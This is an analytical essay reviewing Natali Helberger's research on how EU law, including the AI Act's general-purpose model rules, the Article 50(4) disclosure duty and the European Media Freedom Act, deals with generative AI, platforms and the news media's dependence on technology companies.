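In February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023) argued in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* that the draft did not fit generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request. The draft classified AI systems by the purpose intended by the provider, the company that develops the system. Systems intended for listed high-risk areas would have to meet strict requirements, while most others would face few or none. This suits a program built to rank job applicants, but a chatbot's users decide whether it judges CVs, grades essays or writes poems.

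Helberger and Diakopoulos saw two ways to apply the draft to generative AI and objected to both. If the duties begin only when somebody uses a system in a high-risk area, they begin too late, because any flaws in the training data have already spread into many applications. A provider could also escape the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions. If a system instead counts as high-risk because somebody might use it that way, all generative AI is high-risk and the law over-regulates. They therefore proposed a separate "general-risk" category with duties suited to these systems.

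The new duties would cover what they call extraction fairness, meaning how companies get their data and whether the people who created it know, agree, and receive credit or payment. They put ChatGPT's training data at 300 billion words, including news reports and literature. The draft's rules on data were mainly about accuracy, completeness and bias, so a dataset could meet them even if it was collected unfairly.

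Helberger and Diakopoulos also suggested that providers of very large models should regularly look for systemic risks and reduce them, as very large platforms must under Article 34 of the DSA. They preferred this to fixing a list of risks in an annex that is difficult to change. ChatGPT had 100 million active users within months, and nobody could predict what risks would follow. The European Parliament was concentrating on content people might mistake for real, but the risks could equally come from factual errors or from people relying on ChatGPT as a lawyer.

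Third, if the law doesn't settle what a system is for, the contract between provider and user will. OpenAI already had its own list of riskier uses, including news and health care, and imposed extra obligations on customers in those fields. The authors thought such terms useful but wanted regulators to examine whether they are fair and adequate, because the company that writes them usually knows more than its customers, has more bargaining power, and has a legal incentive to shift liability onto those customers.

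OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibited using ChatGPT for election campaigns. Helberger and de Vreese (2024), in *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, explain that a party that did so anyway would break the terms and take on most of the provider's legal duties, including responsibility for the quality of training data the party cannot control.

The legal scholars Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer argued in 2023 that rules should target concrete high-risk uses and not the model. This is attractive because the same model may help one person write a poem and another decide who gets a loan, and only the second use calls for strict rules. It works less well for defects that only the provider can repair. It also can't deal with extraction fairness, because any wrong to the people who wrote the training texts happens before anyone uses the model. But rules for uses can be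 combined with rules for models, so that a bank has duties about how it uses a chatbot and the developer has duties about what went into it.

### What the AI Act did with these ideas

The final Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which have many uses. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Helberger (2024) assessed the rules shortly after the Act entered into force, in *Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention*, an expert opinion for Switzerland's Federal Media Commission.

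The separate rules resemble the general-risk category but are lighter than she wanted. Providers must document how they trained and tested a model (with an exception for open-source models), have a policy on copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act requires them to test a model for risks and reduce any they find only if the model poses systemic risks. Parliament had proposed safeguards against unlawful output, but the final version does not include them.

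The Act does a little for extraction fairness, because the summary may help a newspaper find out that a company trained a model on its articles. But the newspaper can insist on a licence only if it has opted out of such use, and the Act does nothing to encourage collective deals. Helberger fears a growing divide between media organisations that can sue or strike a deal with an AI company and those that can't.

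The proposal for regular risk monitoring has the closest counterpart in the AI Act. Providers of models above a certain threshold of capability or market impact must assess and mitigate systemic risks, a duty that Helberger describes as "echoing" the DSA. She is still dissatisfied because the AI Act does not establish when a fundamental right is at risk or how to judge whether a remedy works. Technology companies therefore have to make decisions that courts and specialised agencies usually make. She calls this a "substantive vacuum". Much the same criticism applies to Article 34 of the DSA, which she and Diakopoulos had recommended as an inspiration the year before.

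Their request for scrutiny of contracts was not met. Helberger lists "governance-by-contract" among the gaps in the Act, and notes that some providers reserve the right to change or stop a service without warning. Others discourage or ban reverse engineering, which journalists may need in order to investigate a model.

There is no evidence that the essay influenced the Act, even where the two are similar. The draft that Helberger and Diakopoulos criticised already defined general-purpose AI and left room for further rules. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites the essay when discussing how ChatGPT surprised legislators, but this shows only that other scholars read it.

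Helberger's more basic complaint in the opinion, and the one closest to her work on recommenders, is that a law about risk requires companies to avoid harm but gives them no incentive to do more for a value such as diversity. Parliament tried and failed to have social media recommenders classified as high-risk, but she warns against expecting too much of the high-risk rules anyway. In this respect she prefers the Council of Europe's AI Convention, a human rights treaty under which states must protect fair access to public debate. She thinks it could support measures to stimulate diversity and inclusiveness in recommenders. She admits that the treaty is vague and that much depends on each government's willingness to act. EU countries also have little room for stricter national rules on AI in the media, because the AI Act harmonises the field.

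### Platforms and the press

A newspaper can have an excellent recommender and still depend on a few technology companies to run it and to reach readers. In *Between the cracks*, Seipp, Helberger and colleagues (2024) distinguish two sources of this dependence. Infrastructural power is control over the technology that the media need, and relational power is having the stronger position when dealing with them. They find that EU law doesn't deal effectively with either. The DSA covers risks to media pluralism but not journalism's dependence on platform infrastructure, and the Digital Markets Act, which aims to ensure fairness in markets dominated by large platforms, focuses more on consumers than on pluralism.

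The European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) comes closer. Article 22 requires member states to assess how media mergers affect pluralism and editorial independence, as well as competition. But it applies only if at least one of the companies involved is a media service provider. If a search company bought an AI firm whose software half of Europe's newsrooms used, Article 22 would presumably not apply.

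Seipp and colleagues support the legal scholar Busch's idea of a "platform infrastructure law", which would give companies public-interest duties when society relies on their systems. As first steps they suggest mandatory fair negotiations, as in telecommunications, and a review of contract terms, much as Helberger and Diakopoulos had proposed for generative AI. They are wary of simply making platforms pay publishers, as Australia has done, because this may strengthen the largest companies on both sides. They want any such payments to come with conditions, such as requiring publishers to disclose how they plan to spend the money. They concede that the infrastructure law needs more research. Fair negotiations would also be of limited use to a local paper that cannot walk away because it has no alternative supplier.

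Article 18 of the EMFA protects the media more directly. Since August 2025, very large platforms have had to inform recognised media organisations before removing their content, though they may still remove it, according to *European Media Freedom Act*, a guide from Luxembourg's media regulator, ALIA. When the act was still a proposal, van Drunen, Helberger and Fahy (2023) warned in *The platform-media relationship in the European Media Freedom Act* that giving the media a special position on platforms could change their role in ways that work against media freedom. *Between the cracks* adds that platforms seem to be allowed to judge whether an organisation claiming this status is editorially independent.

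The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) is more favourable to the rule. It points out that applicants must answer to a regulatory or co-regulatory body, which platforms can contact, so disinformation outlets are less likely to qualify. But it agrees with Seipp and colleagues that the rule leaves out citizen journalists and NGOs.

In *Institutionalising platform dependence* (Internet Policy Review, September 2026), Helberger's Amsterdam colleagues Charis Papaevangelou and Max van Drunen argue that Article 18 lets platforms shape how the law works in practice, and so risks reinforcing the power it should reduce. This is essentially Helberger's 2020 objection, applied to a law designed to protect the press. The Commission published guidelines on Article 18 in February 2026 (Bellissens, 2026, *Publication of guidelines relating to Article 18 of EMFA*). The European Broadcasting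 Union welcomed them but warned that major platforms were still delaying compliance, according to Digital Watch's *EMFA guidance sets expectations for Big Tech media protections*. The delay is consistent with the criticism but doesn't prove it, since companies also delay complying with laws that would weaken them.

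## What changes when newsrooms and readers use generative AI?

A news recommender chooses among articles that journalists have already written, whereas generative AI can write articles, and a chatbot can answer a question about the news without showing the reader any article. In *Generative AI and Democracy*, a study for the Council of Europe, Helberger, de Vreese and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of news workers said they had already used generative AI to produce text. Helberger originally asked which articles a democracy needs people to see. She now also has to ask who wrote the text, who answers the reader and who owns the tools.

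Exposure diversity also becomes harder to measure. The metrics that Vrijenhoek and colleagues designed need a list of articles to score, but someone who asks a chatbot about a new motorway gets only a few paragraphs, which may barely mention the people who want a railway instead, or may omit them.

### The duty to disclose

Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses AI to generate or manipulate a text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, to disclose that it did so. The duty does not apply if a human has reviewed the text or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026. Two weeks earlier, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) set out how to interpret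 it.

The guidelines define public interest broadly, to include politics, the courts, public health, consumer safety, and any cultural or scientific development that people may reasonably debate. An AI-written summary of a newspaper's own report on a town council decision needs a label, even behind a paywall, unless the exemption applies. Celebrity gossip may well fall outside the rule, but a celebrity's libel case would presumably be covered.

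The European Commission interprets the exemption fairly strictly. Reviewers must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spell-check, a quick approval, a check by a second AI system or an editorial policy that nobody applies is not enough. If AI makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off, the publisher loses the exemption. Readers must also be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility. But media companies may rely on their existing editorial processes, so a newspaper that edits its AI-written texts as carefully as its other texts should rarely need to label them.

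Under the guidelines, Article 50(4) does not cover a chatbot's news summary if only the person who asked for it can see it. The chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious, but Article 50 does not require anyone to check the summary. If a newspaper put the same summary on its front page, it would need to label it as AI-generated or have an editor review it.

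### The case against the exemption

Helberger had objected to the exemption two years earlier. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, argues that the exemption goes against what readers want, based on an experiment with 227 people in the Netherlands. Each person saw either a neutral headline about a private donation to the national museum or a politicised one about rising immigration, with a label attributing the article to a human journalist or to AI. Participants then rated statements about the article and its source from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

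The label did not significantly affect whether people would share the article, pay for it or report it as misleading, or how manipulated they felt. Behaviour differed only by topic, with people more inclined to talk about immigration than about the museum. Yet 60.3 per cent agreed that they would feel manipulated if they weren't told that AI had written the news, while 21.5 per cent disagreed.

The authors conclude from this that people would feel manipulated even if an editor had reviewed the text. But the survey statement was about news written by AI "instead of a human journalist" and did not mention editors. Many of those who agreed may have been picturing an article that no human had touched, which Article 50(4) already requires to be labelled. A second version of the statement that mentioned an editor's review would have tested the exemption directly.

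Other evidence gives this view some support. In their Council of Europe study, Helberger and colleagues report a Dutch survey of 1,545 people, who rated articles by humans and AI together as less credible than articles by humans alone, but more credible than articles by AI alone. In the focus groups behind *Public accountability and regulatory expectations for AI in journalism* (2025), 21 Dutch citizens wanted standardised disclosure, for example of sources, and the ability to hold news organisations to account for breaches.

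Piasecki and colleagues also make an argument that does not depend on surveys. Readers trust some writers more than others, and checking an article's facts does not change who wrote it, so readers should know the author whether or not the text is deceptive. On this view, a publisher could omit the label only if a journalist had transformed the AI's text, and paraphrasing would not count. This argument is better than the one based on the 60.3 per cent figure, but it would also seem to require newspapers to disclose that a sub-editor rewrote half a story or that it began as a press release, which they rarely do. The Commission did not adopt the proposal. Under its guidelines, an editor must properly examine the text for the label to be omitted, but does not have to change it.

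The experiment is also weaker evidence than the paper suggests that readers want control as well as information. The paper describes agreement with filtering out news by its source as "moderately high", at an average of 3.85, because it takes 3 as the midpoint of the scale. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so the midpoint is 4 and the average respondent leaned slightly against it. Average agreement was below 4 for all seven forms of control in the survey, including complaining to the news organisation (3.74) and talking to the editor (3.11). A sizeable minority did want these controls, and 38.1 per cent wanted to be able to complain.

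### What a label does to trust

A footnote and an appendix qualify the finding that labels made no difference. People who saw the immigration headline trusted it less if the label named AI than if it named a journalist.

In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, again including Helberger, found a broader effect. The AI label lowered credibility, measured with six combined questions, for both topics. The effect was small, with the label explaining about 3.5 per cent of the variation in scores. The label also made people less willing to share the immigration story, but not the museum story. As before, it did not make them feel more manipulated.

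This is probably not independent confirmation, because the two papers appear to be analyses of the same experiment. The headlines and the participants' demographic figures match those of the 2024 paper. The papers give different numbers of participants, 227 and 286, but the analysis in the later one includes 207 people, and the degrees of freedom in the earlier one imply the same number. A sample of that size could easily miss a small effect.

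Many participants also did not take in the label, although the researchers had highlighted it. The reported percentages imply that 106 people were shown the AI label and that only 47 of them correctly said afterwards that no human had written the article. Another 28 thought a human had written it, and 31 did not know. A label that fewer than half of its readers register can't have much effect on them, so the lack of effects on manipulation may be due more to inattention than to attitudes to AI.

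A newsroom may lose credibility if it labels AI-written news and may make people feel manipulated if it doesn't, which is the dilemma in the title. Morosoli and colleagues want the law to require disclosure at all times, even after editorial review. But their own result can be used to defend the exemption for reviewed text, because the exemption gives editors a reason to check AI drafts. If a label lowers credibility whatever the quality of the text, and every AI-written text must carry one, an editor who spends an hour checking a draft loses as much credibility as one who publishes it unread.

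They propose a better label, an idea Helberger has pursued since. In *Understanding AI transparency*, Helberger, Miotto and Cools (2026) summarise research they collected for a working group of the EU's AI Office. They point out that labels can have different purposes. If a label is only meant to tell people that AI was involved, a simple notice may be enough, provided people see it. Even then, the wording "AI-generated" tends to mislead, because readers assume that AI wrote everything when it may only have edited a journalist's text.

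If the label is meant to help people judge an article, it should include details such as what the AI did, what data it used and which editorial standards apply. "AI drafted this from the museum's press release, and an editor checked the figures" would be more useful than "AI-generated". If the aim is to give readers power, they also need a way to act on the information, such as a filter. Article 50(4) of the AI Act requires publishers to disclose only that AI generated or manipulated the text, and under the Act a reader can complain to a supervisory authority only about a suspected breach.

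### Readers in six countries

Most of this evidence is Dutch, and attitudes elsewhere can be quite different. For *Citizens’ attitudes toward AI in journalism and authenticity* (2026), Morosoli, Mattis and colleagues, including Helberger, surveyed 6,961 people in representative samples from Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. South Africans and Brazilians were more optimistic about AI in journalism, while people in the Western countries were more sceptical. Opinions also varied a good deal within each country, partly depending on whether people used generative AI themselves.

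Respondents in all six countries were reluctant to share AI-supported news. Those in Western countries in particular tended to say they would ignore it, although the Council of Europe study, which describes a survey in the same six countries, reports that Danes and Americans were willing to read it. Respondents in every country associated authentic journalism with humans, specifically with journalists' character and values, which suggests that a label disclosing AI use addresses only part of what they care about. But stated intentions are a poor predictor of behaviour, because more and more people who express doubts about AI-written news get their information from chatbots and AI search summaries.

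### Who answers the reader?

Chatbots usually rely on more than their training to answer questions about current events. In retrieval-augmented generation, software first searches a separate collection of texts, such as the archive of a newspaper that has signed a licensing deal, and the model then uses the results to write its answer. OpenAI has such a deal with the *Financial Times*.

AI answers can still be wrong. Helberger and colleagues cite a 2025 test with 22 public broadcasters in which 45 per cent of AI answers had at least one significant problem, such as invented details or faulty sourcing. Another comparison that year found that all eight AI search tools tested often failed to identify the right article, publisher or link, even for publishers with licensing deals. These products change fast, so the percentages are probably out of date. The question of who is responsible for errors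 remains, because a newspaper's reputation suffers if a chatbot attributes a false claim to it, even though its editors had no chance to correct the answer.

Chatbots also take over part of the editor's role. Their developers influence which sources an answer uses and what it leaves out, which is opinion power in Helberger's sense. Publishers that license their articles get money and visibility, but they also help improve a product that readers may use instead of visiting their site. According to the study, the harm that unequal deals could do to media pluralism is theoretical so far but plausible in the long term.

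Readers who know how to phrase a request can get more out of these systems. They can ask for the opposing view or a local source, while other readers get whatever the system gives by default. Our celebrity reader could learn a great deal about press freedom from a chatbot, but only if he thought to ask. A deliberative recommender would have shown him coverage of the subject without being asked.

Publishers can also offer conversational news recommenders, which suggest and explain articles in a dialogue. These could ask readers what they want instead of guessing from their clicks, which would suit the liberal type well. Helberger's recent publications, as IViR lists them, include *Exploring trust in a conversational news recommender through perceived enjoyment and personalisation* (October 2026). Enjoyment and personalisation may well make people trust such a system, but they are not reasons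 to believe its answers. Under the Commission's reading, a newspaper's chatbot would also seem to fall outside Article 50(4), as ChatGPT does.

### Choosing a cloud as an editorial decision

Newsrooms rarely build these tools themselves. Helberger (2026), in *Infrastructures of Media Freedom*, argues that some technology choices are editorial decisions because they affect the quality of public information. She starts from freedom of expression theory and wants journalism's professional ethics to cover the responsible selection of recommenders, virtual agents, clouds, social networks and generative AI.

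The Council of Europe study gives an example of what she may have in mind. *The Washington Post* developed Arc XP, a system for managing and publishing articles, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The French newspaper *Le Parisien* has adopted it, so even routine tasks there, such as tagging or summarising a story, now pass through Amazon's infrastructure. This makes leaving expensive and gives another company a say in which tools the journalists have, even if it doesn't change what the paper publishes. Researchers call it infrastructural capture when newsrooms can no longer operate sustainably without such a company.

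Few people would dispute that choosing a recommender is an editorial decision, since it determines what readers see. This is less obvious for choosing a cloud provider. *Infrastructures of Media Freedom* limits the claim to "some" technology choices, so an editor would need a way to tell which ones. A reasonable test might be whether the technology affects what the newsroom publishes, or whether the supplier could pressure the newsroom by threatening to withdraw the technology.

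Helberger and colleagues write that small newsrooms often depend on large technology companies because they can't afford anything else, whereas large publishers often prefer these companies' tools to open-source alternatives. The ethical duty to choose responsibly should weigh most heavily on the large publishers, because they have a choice.

*A nightmare to control* (2025), by Piasecki and Helberger, looks at how media organisations buy AI. They interviewed 12 lawyers, technologists and managers and analysed 16 sets of terms and conditions, aiming to give media organisations, especially small and local ones, more power in negotiations. A local paper with five journalists will not renegotiate Amazon's terms on its own. It could still join other papers to buy software, keep its archive in a format that another supplier can read, or decide not to let AI write its court reports. These options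 are modest, and some cost money the paper may not have.

The law offers limited help. Rules on media ownership would not capture the growing influence of an outside company's AI on a newspaper's decisions if the paper's owner, editors and sources of income stayed the same. *Safeguarding media freedom from infrastructural reliance on AI companies* notes that lawmakers and legal scholars have focused more on platforms' control over audiences than on the power of AI companies inside newsrooms. According to MediaLaws' *Cloud Concentration is a Media Freedom Problem*, the infrastructure behind the news is opaque even to specialists and enforcers.

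Helberger's legal fiction *FutureNewsCorp, or how the AI Act changed the future of news* (2024) tells the story of Europe's largest news company in 2043. It argues that the AI Act, still a draft when she wrote it, could move decisions about the responsible use of AI from editors and regulators to developers and standards bodies. The story can't show that this will happen, but it shows why she treats buying software as a question of who governs the news.

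### Beyond safe technology

In a June 2026 Council of Europe study, Helberger, Claes de Vreese and 11 colleagues argue more generally that making AI safe is not enough, because its effect on democracy also depends on who controls it and whether institutions such as newspapers can choose tools that fit their values. They therefore want governments to promote "public interest innovation", which puts the interests of society as a whole above the profits of a few companies.

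The study assumes that a language model predicts the next word without understanding what it writes or having any sense of truth. It bases this on a 2021 paper by Bender and colleagues, published the year before ChatGPT appeared. Whether the description fits current models is disputed, and the study does not test it. Little else in the study depends on this assumption. For example, a newsroom that can't leave its cloud supplier has the same problem whether or not the supplier's model understands language.

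Helberger and her co-authors see benefits for journalism. AI can turn articles into audio or plain-language summaries, and journalists in Venezuela have used AI-generated presenters to protect themselves from prosecution. They also warn of errors, lost audiences and a widening gap between rich and poor newsrooms, which may encourage mergers and leave some regions without local news. They think citizens worry about visible risks, such as mistaking a machine for a person, and overlook dependence on technology companies. That may be true, but survey respondents may simply not have been thinking about dependence when they answered questions about risks.

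The first group of recommendations is for the Council of Europe to give more substantive guidance on what counts as a risk to democracy and how AI can advance democracy. The second covers ways to encourage public interest innovation, such as considering human rights when public bodies buy technology and putting open datasets, decentralisation and interoperability ahead of scale. The third concerns democracies' ability to govern AI, and includes mapping and reducing dependence, building public infrastructure, monitoring AI in elections, and giving citizens, researchers and investigative reporters a larger role.

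These proposals continue Helberger's complaint that laws about risk give companies no reason to do more for diversity. They also leave the Council of Europe to define her central term, public interest innovation. A deliberative democrat might want a public chatbot that presents opposing arguments calmly, while a critical democrat might want money for migrant organisations to build their own chatbots.

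The study describes GPT-NL, a Dutch-language model based on consent and fair payment for publishers, which a Dutch consortium led by the research organisation TNO is developing. DPG Media, Mediahuis and the news agency ANP have agreed to license their archives. The project might one day give local papers a supplier they could trust more than the present ones. But a competitive model needs a great deal of money, years of political support, and computing power, much of which a few dominant companies control.
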